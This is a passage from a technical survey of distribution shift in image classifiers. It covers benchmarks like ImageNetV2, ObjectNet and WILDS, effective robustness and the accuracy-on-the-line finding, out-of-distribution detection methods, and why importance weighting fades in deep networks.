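Averaged over the corruptions, ResNet-50 made about 23% fewer errors than AlexNet. But it also made far fewer errors on clean images, and corruption added about 5% more errors for ResNet-50 than for AlexNet. This suggests that ResNet-50 did better on corrupted images because it was better at recognising objects in general, without being any more robust to corruption.

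Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new images by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could, with the same photo-sharing site and much the same labelling process. Accuracy on this set, ImageNetV2, was 11 to 14 points lower than on the original test set. The ranking of the models hardly changed, though it should have if years of competition on one test set had produced models that were good at that test set only.

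The authors attributed the fall to the new images being slightly harder. When they kept only the images on which the human labellers agreed most strongly, the fall disappeared. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) point out in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that people achieve similar accuracy on both sets, so "harder" seems to mean harder for networks.

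The third and most drastic change came with *ObjectNet* (2019), for which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues asked people to photograph household objects at home in randomly chosen poses, rooms and viewpoints, such as a chair lying on its side or a hammer on a bed. Accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points on the 113 of its 313 classes that overlap with ImageNet's. Because everything except the meaning of the labels changed, the drop can't be split neatly between pose, room and photographer. Later criticism also found problems with some labels, but Taori and colleagues note that a substantial drop remained after allowing for them.

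### The WILDS collection

*WILDS* (2021), by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, brought together ten data sets with shifts that arise in real applications. In its Camelyon17 task, a network decides whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour. The tissue slides come from hospitals that stain and scan them differently. Average accuracy was 93.2% at the training hospitals and 70.3% at a new one.

For several tasks, WILDS also separates the effect of the shift from the difficulty of the test data, which Torralba and Efros's figures do not. In FMoW, a network identifies the use of land or buildings in satellite images. It is trained on images from before 2013, tested on images from 2016 onwards, and scored by its accuracy in the region of the world where it does worst. That accuracy was 32.3%, compared with 48.6% on the same test for a network whose training set included some images from the later period.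 The test is therefore hard even without the shift, which lowers accuracy by about another 16 points.

### Effective robustness

The network that is most accurate on shifted data can also be the one whose accuracy falls most. Taori and colleagues give an example in which one model has 80% accuracy on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while another has 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. An engineer who has to use one of them on the shifted data should prefer the second, but a researcher who wants to know which training method protects against the shift should look harder at the first.

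Their solution is to ask what shifted accuracy a model *ought* to have, given its matched accuracy. They took 78 ordinary ImageNet models, plotted each one's two accuracies, and fitted a line through the points. If $\beta(x)$ is the height of that line at matched accuracy $x$, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{matched}}(f))$$

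An ordinary model has a $\rho$ of about zero, however accurate it is. A point above the line represents a model that is more accurate on shifted data than its accuracy on matched data predicts.

Percentages are a poor scale for fitting the line because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% cuts them by only 2%. Taori and colleagues therefore applied the logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, to the accuracies on both axes before fitting. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) used a similar function, the probit, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The probit turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2.

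Suppose the fitted line on the probit scale has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.4. To read off a prediction, take the probit of the matched accuracy, subtract 0.4 and convert back:

| Matched accuracy | Probit | Minus 0.4 | Predicted shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.12 | 55% |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.44 | 67% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.88 | 81% |

A model with 80% accuracy on matched data and 72% on shifted data lies 5 points above this line. A model with 90% and 78% lies 3 points below it, even though it gets more of the shifted images right.

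A positive $\rho$ means little by itself, because a method can raise it by lowering matched accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method produces. Their results for adversarially trained models, which are trained on images altered to cause errors, show why this is needed. On a test built from neighbouring video frames, these models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions had shifted accuracy 8.5 points lower on average than without adversarial training.

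Across 204 models, most methods meant to improve robustness did almost nothing on unmodified photographs, including methods that helped with artificial corruptions. The main exception was training on more, and more varied, data, which helped modestly. Three of the best results on the new photo collections were 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 percentage points above the accuracy predicted from the models' scores on the original test set, and one model trained on 300 million images scored slightly below its prediction.

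### Why so many models fall on one line

Miller and colleagues repeated the exercise with more than 3,000 models and many more shifts. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variation in shifted performance that the line accounts for on the probit scale. CIFAR-10 is a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and iWildCam is a WILDS task that uses camera-trap photographs from around the world.

| Shift | $R^2$ | Models |
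|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| FMoW to later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam to new cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam to new cameras, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

It is hard to move a model off the line. On a remake of the CIFAR-10 test, using a larger network, a different optimiser, early stopping or only 1% of the training data changed accuracy but left the model on the line. Even old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by its most similar training examples, followed the trend. CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned web images, lay slightly above the line.

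The authors offer a simple model of how this could happen. There are two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. The inputs of each class form a round normal cloud in $d$ dimensions, with its centre at $\mu y$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$, and for such a classifier the probit of accuracy has a neat form:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{matched}}) = \frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sigma\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

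Now let the shift shrink the centres by a factor $\alpha$, widen the clouds by a factor $\gamma$, and push the centres by an amount $\beta$ (here just a number) in a random direction $\Delta$. Substituting $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$ for $\mu$ and $\gamma\sigma$ for $\sigma$ gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{matched}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}$$

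The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, which is the same for every classifier. The second term is the deviation from that line. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the second term is close to zero and every classifier lies near the line.

The proof requires $\Delta$ to be independent of $\theta$. This is plausible for a new batch of photographs, but much less so when the shift reverses a cue the models learned to use, because $\Delta$ then lies along $\theta$. Miller and colleagues make the same point about an adversary who picks $\Delta$ after seeing the models.

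They also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new one. Random noise on CIFAR-10 gave an $R^2$ of only 0.44. In the simple model, the line should hold if the noise varies across pixels in the same pattern as the images do, and when they used noise like that, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. The theory therefore made at least one correct prediction, though it is still far from a theory that covers photographs.

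### Is better matched accuracy enough?

If the line always holds and slopes upwards, engineers can raise shifted accuracy just by raising matched accuracy, without special methods for distribution shift. Miller and colleagues are more cautious and say it's unclear whether raising matched accuracy is the best or only way to raise shifted accuracy. People have also read the line as evidence that spurious correlations seldom matter in practice, because a model that gained matched accuracy from a shortcut should have lost accuracy on the shifted test.

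Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, reply that most of these benchmarks couldn't have detected such a model. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the classifier that looks only at the ground was right 95% of the time on matched photographs. Suppose another classifier looks only at the animal and is right 90% of the time, whatever the background.

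If 92% of the animals in the shifted test stand on their usual ground, the ground classifier scores 92% and still ranks first. Higher matched accuracy then goes with higher shifted accuracy, and the benchmark rewards the shortcut. The ranking reverses only when the share falls below 90%. A benchmark can therefore change the images a lot and lower accuracy without testing for the shortcut. The paper proves that when a benchmark does test for it, the strong upward line between matched and shifted accuracy should not appear.

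Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a medical example from Sanmi Koyejo, one of the paper's authors. In a set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A network that relies on the tube will do well at any hospital whose archive also consists of treated patients, but it will miss untreated patients, the people it is meant to find.

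I think the argument succeeds against the claim that shortcuts are rare.

A team that expects only mild changes, such as a repeat of ImageNet, can still reasonably take the line as good news.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched existing benchmarks for these hidden failures. They trained up to 4,200 models per data set and recorded which shifted images each model classified correctly. They then used a search procedure called OODSelect to find the shifted images on which models with higher accuracy on unshifted data did worse.

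On the Terra Incognita camera traps, the correlation between matched and shifted accuracy was 0.89 over all images from the new site. It was −0.77 on a subset of up to 1,000 images, about 16% of the total. Many of the bobcats in this subset were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the images left out showed bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation was 0.86 overall and −0.60 on a subset with 77% of the images.

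A search for a pattern can turn one up by chance, so the researchers chose the images with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. Random subsets still showed a positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified images showed little correlation either way, so hard images or bad labels alone don't explain the reversal. In PACS, a set of photographs and drawings, the researchers could find only a small subset that showed the reversal.

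The method doesn't identify the feature responsible. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data together with irrelevant features can also turn the correlation negative. A downward line is a good reason to suspect a shortcut, but confirming one requires inspecting the models' internals or making a controlled change to the images.

### Which benchmarks still separate models

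For the models of 2025 and 2026, a benchmark's usefulness depends on what it is supposed to add to the ordinary test. ImageNetV2 adds very little for models trained in the standard way, because their accuracy on the ordinary test already predicts their ImageNetV2 accuracy almost exactly. FMoW is similar, and *Spawrious* (2023) notes that FMoW's later test images don't reverse the spurious correlations in its training data. ImageNet-C can still rank models by their tolerance of noise and blur, but Taori and colleagues found that such rankings were a poor guide to how models handle unmodified photographs.

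Camelyon17 and Terra Incognita remain more useful as tests. Camelyon17 distinguishes models that score alike on the matched test, and both datasets contain large subsets on which the usual ranking of models reverses. *WildIng* (2026) still uses Terra Incognita, alongside camera traps from the African savanna, to test whether wildlife models work in a new region. CivilComments, a WILDS task about toxic comments, belongs in the same group because OODSelect found that the ranking reverses on a subset containing nearly half of its shifted examples. These results come from ordinary classifiers, and the study's language models only went up to GPT-2, so the results don't establish how the large general-purpose models of 2026 would rank.

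Pretraining also makes a high score harder to interpret. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues point out that results on these benchmarks have improved dramatically, but that the improvement may come from stronger pretrained networks rather than better methods for handling shift.

Several methods estimate a model's accuracy on new data from unlabelled examples alone. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared ten of them on 29 shifted data sets and found that they work on artificial corruptions but perform poorly on varied natural shifts. So a hospital that wants to know how well a network will do on its own patients still has to label some of its own X-rays.

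## Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs, from 2014

Labelling X-rays is slow, so it would help if the network could flag the images it is likely to get wrong. Classifiers already output a probability for the predicted class, known as the confidence, but it is often high even for an input as unsuitable as a knee X-ray sent to the pneumonia classifier by mistake. This is partly because of the formula used to calculate it.

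### How softmax divides the probability

The last layer of a network gives each of the $K$ known classes a score $z_k$, or logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a chest classifier gives a knee X-ray a score of 4 for pneumonia, 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 for healthy. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The three probabilities always add up to 100%, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "none of these".

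Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 might mean that the image has little in common with any class, but they give the same probabilities as scores of 6, 3 and 2, because only the differences between scores matter. Confidence is low only when the top scores are nearly equal, and ordinary training doesn't teach the network to produce such scores for unfamiliar images, because it includes no such images. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise.

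### Images made to fool a network

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for meaningless images that a network would classify with high confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which changes images at random and keeps a change if it raises the network's confidence in some class. Starting from random pixels, the algorithm took fewer than 50 rounds to produce images that looked like static to people but that a digit classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence.

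High confidence was harder to produce on ImageNet. After 20,000 rounds of changing individual pixels, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, though 45 classes had an image above 99%. The researchers then generated images with a method that favours regular patterns, such as stripes and repeated shapes. The median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs.

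People couldn't recognise these images, but could often see the connection once they knew the label. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an image only needs features that set a class apart from the others, not the whole object.

Some of the images also fooled a second network with a different design. Adding a "fooling images" class and retraining did not solve the problem for digits, because the algorithm could find new images that fooled the retrained network. Still, a hospital is unlikely to receive images that someone has optimised in this way, so the experiment doesn't show how often a network gives misleadingly confident answers to ordinary unfamiliar inputs.

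### Why confidence can grow with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the problem follows from the structure of ReLU networks, a very common type. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

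Take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Since there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the score of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. If $k^*$ is the class with the largest $v_k^\top x$, its probability is

$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k^*} e^{\alpha\,(v_l - v_{k^*})^\top x \,+\, a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

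Every $(v_l - v_{k^*})^\top x$ is negative, so each exponential shrinks towards zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the confidence approaches 100%. In the knee example, doubling the scores to 8, 2 and 0 raises it from 93.6% to 99.7%. The proof requires that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in a region, which is true of practically any trained network. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only means that $\alpha$ must be larger to reach the same confidence.

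Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't directly cover images, because pixel values have a maximum, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. But when they scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident and then forced the pixels back into the valid range, the network's confidence was still above 95% for 99.9% of the images.

As a remedy, they trained the network to give every class an equal probability on noise, including the worst nearby variants they could find. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this cut average confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. On photographs of house numbers, confidence fell from 80% to 26%. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 other classes, it stayed at 76.4%. The training therefore lowered confidence on images that look very different from the training data, but not on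 unfamiliar objects in similar photographs.

### Ranking inputs by confidence

A confidence of 91% on noise is less of a problem if real digits usually get 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore proposed a simple detector that flags any input whose maximum softmax probability falls below a threshold. To evaluate the detector without choosing a threshold, they used the AUROC (called the AUC in the pneumonia study), which here is the chance that a random familiar input gets a higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one.

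| Training data | Foreign data | Average confidence on foreign data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 92% | 85% |
| Newspaper text | Blog text | 93% | 61% |

The last row comes from a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. According to the paper, the blogs were unusually close to its training data. In the other rows the ranking is good, although the confidence itself is misleading. Reviews of newer methods still use this simple detector as a competitive baseline.

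Using a detector requires choosing a threshold, so papers often report the FPR95, the share of foreign inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. Suppose a hospital processes 990 chest X-rays and 10 stray knee X-rays, and the FPR95 is 60%. The detector would flag about 50 chest X-rays and four knee X-rays, so staff would check about 54 images and still miss six knee X-rays.

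### Density models

A classifier learns only which label goes with an input, so a seemingly more direct way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to train a second model to estimate $p(x)$, how common each input is, and reject those with a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, a network that computes an image's density exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of images of things like dogs, horses and trucks, then gave it photographs of house numbers.

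Glow assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. In bits per dimension, where lower means more likely, the house numbers averaged 2.389 and CIFAR-10 averaged 3.464. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, and a typical house number had a density about $2^{3300}$ times as high. Two other kinds of density model made the same mistake. A Glow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes a general tendency of density models to assign higher likelihoods to foreign data that are "simpler" than the training data.

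An input can have a high density without being typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody would ever see it, because nearly every real sequence has about 600 heads. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore test whether the likelihoods are close to those usual for the training data, so that unusually high values are suspicious too. The test caught the foreign data in several of the difficult cases.

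A more basic limitation is that even a perfect density model can fail to give the best ranking. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this in one dimension. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and foreign ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Ranking by the true density of the familiar inputs gives an AUROC of about 86%, because −1.5 and 1.5 get the same score even though foreign inputs are rarely negative. A badly wrong model centred far to the left gives 92%, because it ranks inputs by how far right they lie. The best ranking depends on the ratio of the foreign density to the familiar one, much like an importance weight, and nobody knows the foreign density in advance.

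### Tests on whole batches

A hospital often has examples of the new data, because a changed scanner affects every image. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways to test whether a batch of new inputs comes from the same distribution as the old ones. The best method overall reuses the classifier to compute softmax probabilities for both batches, then measures, for each class, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It reports a shift if any gap is too large to be chance, after correcting for testing several classes at once.

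This method detected 19% of the simulated shifts with 10 images, 47% with 100 and 79% with 10,000. It detected large shifts more than half the time with about 20 images, but needed thousands to do the same for small ones.

However, a detected shift may be harmless. One data set shows objects on a turntable, and the researchers used half the angles for training and the other half for testing. The method correctly found a difference, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall. The method also flagged the standard split of the handwritten digits into training and test sets, apparently because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

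Rabanser and colleagues checked whether a shift was harmful by training a second classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, then having the most distinctly new inputs labelled and testing the original classifier on them. This separated harmful shifts from harmless ones with only one label for every 100 to 1,000 images. But the method still needs some labels, because the batch test alone can't show whether a shift is harmful.

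### Foreign inputs with a familiar background

All the detectors above look for something unusual about an input. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2021) examined out-of-distribution inputs that contain the feature the network has wrongly learned to rely on. They used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land. Their out-of-distribution images showed water or land with no birds.

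The network labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes as waterbirds. The FPR95 on empty scenes was 59.9% when the background had no correlation with the kind of bird in training, and 74.4% when 90% of the birds were on their usual background. That rise is not much larger than the variation between the four training runs. The evidence is clearer for images that had little to do with birds or backgrounds. For one set of these, the FPR95 rose from 19.7% to 57.4%, so the spurious correlation also made unrelated images harder to detect.

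Ming and colleagues also compared detectors that use the softmax output with detectors that use the network's features. A common one of the second kind is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the features $\varphi(x)$ are from the nearest class average $\mu_c$, relative to the ordinary spread $\Sigma$ of the training data:

$$d(x) = \min_c\ (\varphi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (\varphi(x)-\mu_c)$$

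The table gives the FPR95 on Waterbirds, with 70% of birds on their usual background, and on CelebA, a set of portraits. The CelebA network learned to recognise grey hair from data in which most grey-haired people were men. The out-of-distribution images that shared the male cue were of bald men.

| Foreign images | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: empty scenes | 74.7% | 69.4% |
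| Waterbirds: unrelated images | 47.5% | 0.8% |
| CelebA: bald men | 83.7% | 78.8% |
| CelebA: unrelated images | 22.6% | 2.3% |

Using the network's features to detect unfamiliar images almost solves the problem when the images are unrelated to the training data, but barely helps when they share the spurious cue. If a network represents a waterbird largely by its water, an empty lake produces similar features, so a detector that relies on them classifies the lake as familiar. The detector is therefore least reliable where the network has learned the wrong features.

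### Do detectors measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that the problem with out-of-distribution detection extends well beyond spurious cues. Feature-based detectors measure whether an input's features are unusual, and softmax-based detectors measure whether the choice between known labels is uncertain. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

In one demonstration, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs as unfamiliar gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had not learned how cats differ from dogs because it didn't need to know this to tell cats from trucks, so its features for the two animals overlapped almost completely. No detector that uses only those features can recover the difference.

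Networks can also assign low confidence to familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects and so have more than one reasonable label, which lowers the network's confidence. Softmax-based detectors separated these photographs from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, these detectors had an average FPR95 above 60%.

The usual fixes help only partly. Outlier exposure, which trains the network to be uncertain on a collection of foreign images, improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes, but it also lowered accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%. Bai and colleagues found a similar trade-off with corrupted digits. An extra "other" class worked only for foreign images similar to those in training. Very large pretrained networks did better, but on a hard ImageNet test, even a classifier trained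 on the features of both familiar and foreign images had an error of over 5%.

The case for detection is mainly practical. Hendrycks and Gimpel conceded from the start that softmax probabilities are poor measures of confidence, but argued that they were still useful for detection. Li and colleagues themselves accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. Some bad results come from flaws in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found one benchmark where the "foreign" set included a class from the training data. The AUROC was 0.326, worse than guessing, and rose to 0.911 once a change of protocol removed the overlap. The paper presents this finding as a complement to Li and colleagues' argument, not a rebuttal.

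On current benchmarks, detection works well for inputs that are very different from the training data. *Vision Also You Need* (2026), which uses a language model that also accepts images, reports an average AUROC of 99.56% and an FPR95 of 4.33% on these "far" cases. "Near" cases, such as a dog breed missing from a set of other breeds, remain difficult. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 84.16% and an FPR95 of 60.90% for a CLIP-based detector on NINCO, a near test for ImageNet.

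Results also depend heavily on which unfamiliar images a benchmark contains. *AOE* (2026) reports that outlier exposure on a CIFAR-100 network has an AUROC of 99.89% against one set of small photographs and 76.70% against CIFAR-10. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that several existing detectors are strongly biased towards particular data sets. A hospital could reasonably expect a good modern detector to catch a knee X-ray sent to a chest X-ray classifier by mistake. A chest X-ray showing a lung disease that was not among the classes resembles the training images more closely, and if the detector did no better on such X-rays than on NINCO, it would accept about six in ten of them.

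## Why the classical corrections do little for deep networks, from 2018

A detector can only reject images, so a hospital that wants correct answers from its new scanner still needs a better classifier. The classical method was to weight the training examples, and engineers kept using it with deep networks. Shimodaira had shown that, with enough data, weighting helps only a misspecified model. This gave engineers a reason to doubt the method, because a deep network can usually fit every training example.

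### Cats, dogs and weights of 256 to 1

Byrd and Lipton tested the effect of importance weights in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019, first circulated in 2018). They trained a small network to distinguish 5,000 cat images from 5,000 dog images, all from CIFAR-10, and multiplied the loss on one class by a constant. The 17 weightings ranged from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs (passes over the data) and recorded the share of test images it labelled as dogs.

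Early in training, the networks with a high weight on dogs labeled more images as dogs. The differences then shrank, and by the end there was no clear relation between the weights and the share of images labeled as dogs. This was also true of photographs from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes.

Two networks can label the same number of images as dogs and still disagree about which ones, so Byrd and Lipton compared the labels image by image. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings agreed on a test image's label. Networks with the same weighting but different random seeds agreed 78% of the time. The 82% is slightly inflated by comparison, because each weighting's label was a majority vote of nine networks, which varies less than a single network's label. Even so, if the weights had a large and lasting effect, agreement between weightings should have been well below 78%.

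Since the weights depended only on the class, this tests the correction for label shift, not covariate shift. A photograph of a cat shows a cat however common cats are, so the ideal classifier doesn't change with the class frequencies, and perhaps the weights *should* have no effect. To check, the authors flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. An image that looks like a cat then has a 5% chance of carrying the label "dog". If "dog" labels count 256 times as much as "cat" labels, the weighted odds are 12.8 to 0.95 in favour of "dog", and the ideal classifier for the weighted loss would label every cat a dog. The trained networks instead fitted the flipped labels along with the rest, and the weights still made little difference.

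The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, runs with extreme weightings took over 100 epochs to settle, whereas engineers normally train it for three or four. Lipton and colleagues had reported success with label-shift weights on CIFAR-10 after ten epochs, but some networks take up to 200 to settle. Weights can therefore help a team that stops training early, though how much depends on when it stops.

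Some common additions to training also preserve part of the effect:

| Addition | What it does | Do the weights matter after long training? |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Hardly |
| L2 regularisation | Penalises large network parameters | Partly |
| Batch normalisation | Rescales the signals between layers | Partly |
| Dropout | Switches off random units during training | Hardly |

With L2 regularisation, how much the weights affect the network depends on the penalty strength, which is unrelated to the test distribution. A team that has correctly calculated a weight of 5 for its night images cannot know which penalty would make the network behave as if each night image counted five times.

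By contrast, when Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class from the training set, the networks labelled more images as the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance.

### Why the weights stop mattering

Byrd and Lipton took their hypothesis from a proof by Soudry and colleagues about linear classifiers on separable data, meaning data that the classifier can get entirely right. Two training points are enough to show the mechanism. Put a cat at $x=-1$ and a dog at $x=1$, and let the classifier's score be $a(x-c)$, where positive means "dog". The boundary is at $c$, and $a$ sets how steeply the score rises on either side of it. Give the dog a weight of $w$ and use the exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy when answers are confident and correct:

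$$L = w\,e^{-a(1-c)} + e^{-a(1+c)}$$

For a fixed steepness, setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives the best boundary:

$$c = -\frac{\ln w}{2a}$$

With a weight of 256, the boundary is at −0.92 when $a=3$, so almost the whole space between the two animals counts as "dog". The boundary moves to −0.28 at $a=10$ and −0.03 at $a=100$.

Training keeps increasing $a$ because, once both points are on the correct side, a steeper score always lowers the loss. No finite value of $a$ is best. The boundary moves towards zero, the midpoint between the two points. This is the maximum-margin boundary, the one as far as possible from both points.

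The same thing happens with many points. If $m_i$ is the distance of point $i$ from the boundary and $a$ is again the steepness, its weighted loss is

$$w_i\,e^{-a m_i} = e^{-(a m_i - \ln w_i)}$$

The weight contributes a constant, $\ln w_i$, while $a m_i$ grows without limit, so the points nearest the boundary come to dominate the total loss. At $a=10$, a point at distance 1 has about 22,000 times the loss of a point at distance 2. The final boundary therefore depends on where the nearest points lie, which the weights don't change.

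This accounts for most of what Byrd and Lipton saw. L2 regularisation stops the parameters from growing, so $a$ stays finite and the importance weights keep some influence. Dropout doesn't penalise large parameters, so it doesn't have this effect. Deleting examples can remove the points that determine the boundary. The explanation fits batch normalisation less well, because the last layer's parameters still became large, and Byrd and Lipton leave its mechanism open.

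Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved versions of this observation. For a linear classifier on separable data, they show that after $t$ steps the gap between the direction of the parameters and the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant divided by $\log t$. The importance weights affect only the constant. Halving this bound requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million, which fits with how slowly the effect faded in the experiments. Weights that favour the points nearest the final boundary speed up training. For a class of nonlinear networks, they prove that the margin reaches the same maximum whatever the weights, provided that regularisation is vanishingly weak. The proof requires networks without bias terms, the constants that most real networks add in each layer.

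If the classifier can't separate the training data, importance weights shift its boundary permanently, as they did for a straight line fitted to a curve. Early stopping and strong regularisation also preserve the weights' influence, but they change the margin too, so accuracy may not improve. The result therefore doesn't apply to a network that has more data than it can fit, or one that sees each example only once or twice.

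Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat-and-dog experiment with three random seeds and weights up to 128:1. The predicted share of dogs converged to one half by about epoch 230 for every weighting. L2 regularisation again restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout did not. Vo also tested covariate shift by merging cats with dogs into "animal" and cars with trucks into "vehicle", then changing the mix within each class. Test accuracy was about 50.3% with or without weights, which is near chance. Animals and vehicles should be easy to tell apart, so this result probably reflects a fault in the set-up and provides little evidence about reweighting.

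### Estimating weights for images

For photographs, the weights are also hard to estimate. Density-ratio methods such as KLIEP worked on a handful of input variables, but a small colour image has thousands. One could estimate the ratio from a trained network's features instead, but training that network properly requires the weights. Fang, Lu and colleagues, including Sugiyama, call this a circular dependency in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (2020).

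Fang and colleagues proved that the density ratio is the same for features as for images if the features lose no information. If they lose some information, the weights can be badly wrong. In the day-and-night example, the correct weight for a night image was 5. If the features don't distinguish night from day, the training data and the data in use look the same, and every image gets a weight of 1. They found that features from a network trained without weights were only slightly better than no features.

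Their solution, dynamic importance weighting, alternates between the two tasks. All the weights start at 1 and the network trains for a few epochs. From then on, at each step, the method

1. takes a small batch of training examples and a small batch of labelled examples from the test distribution;
2. computes the network's current loss on every example in both;
3. chooses weights that make the distribution of training losses resemble the distribution of test losses;
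4. updates the network with those weights, then discards them.

The weights now only have to make the weighted training loss match the test loss for the current network, which is much easier than matching the true density ratio. The method may also avoid some of the fading, because it can effectively delete examples by giving them a weight of exactly zero, whereas Xu and colleagues assume that every weight stays above a positive minimum. But unlike classical reweighting, the method requires labels from the test distribution.

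### When the test data go beyond the training data

As with the infant X-rays, no weight can make up for inputs that are missing from the training set. In *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), again with Sugiyama, distinguish four relations between the two supports. In terms of the chest X-ray classifier, they are:

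| Supports | Trained on | Used on | Weighted training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
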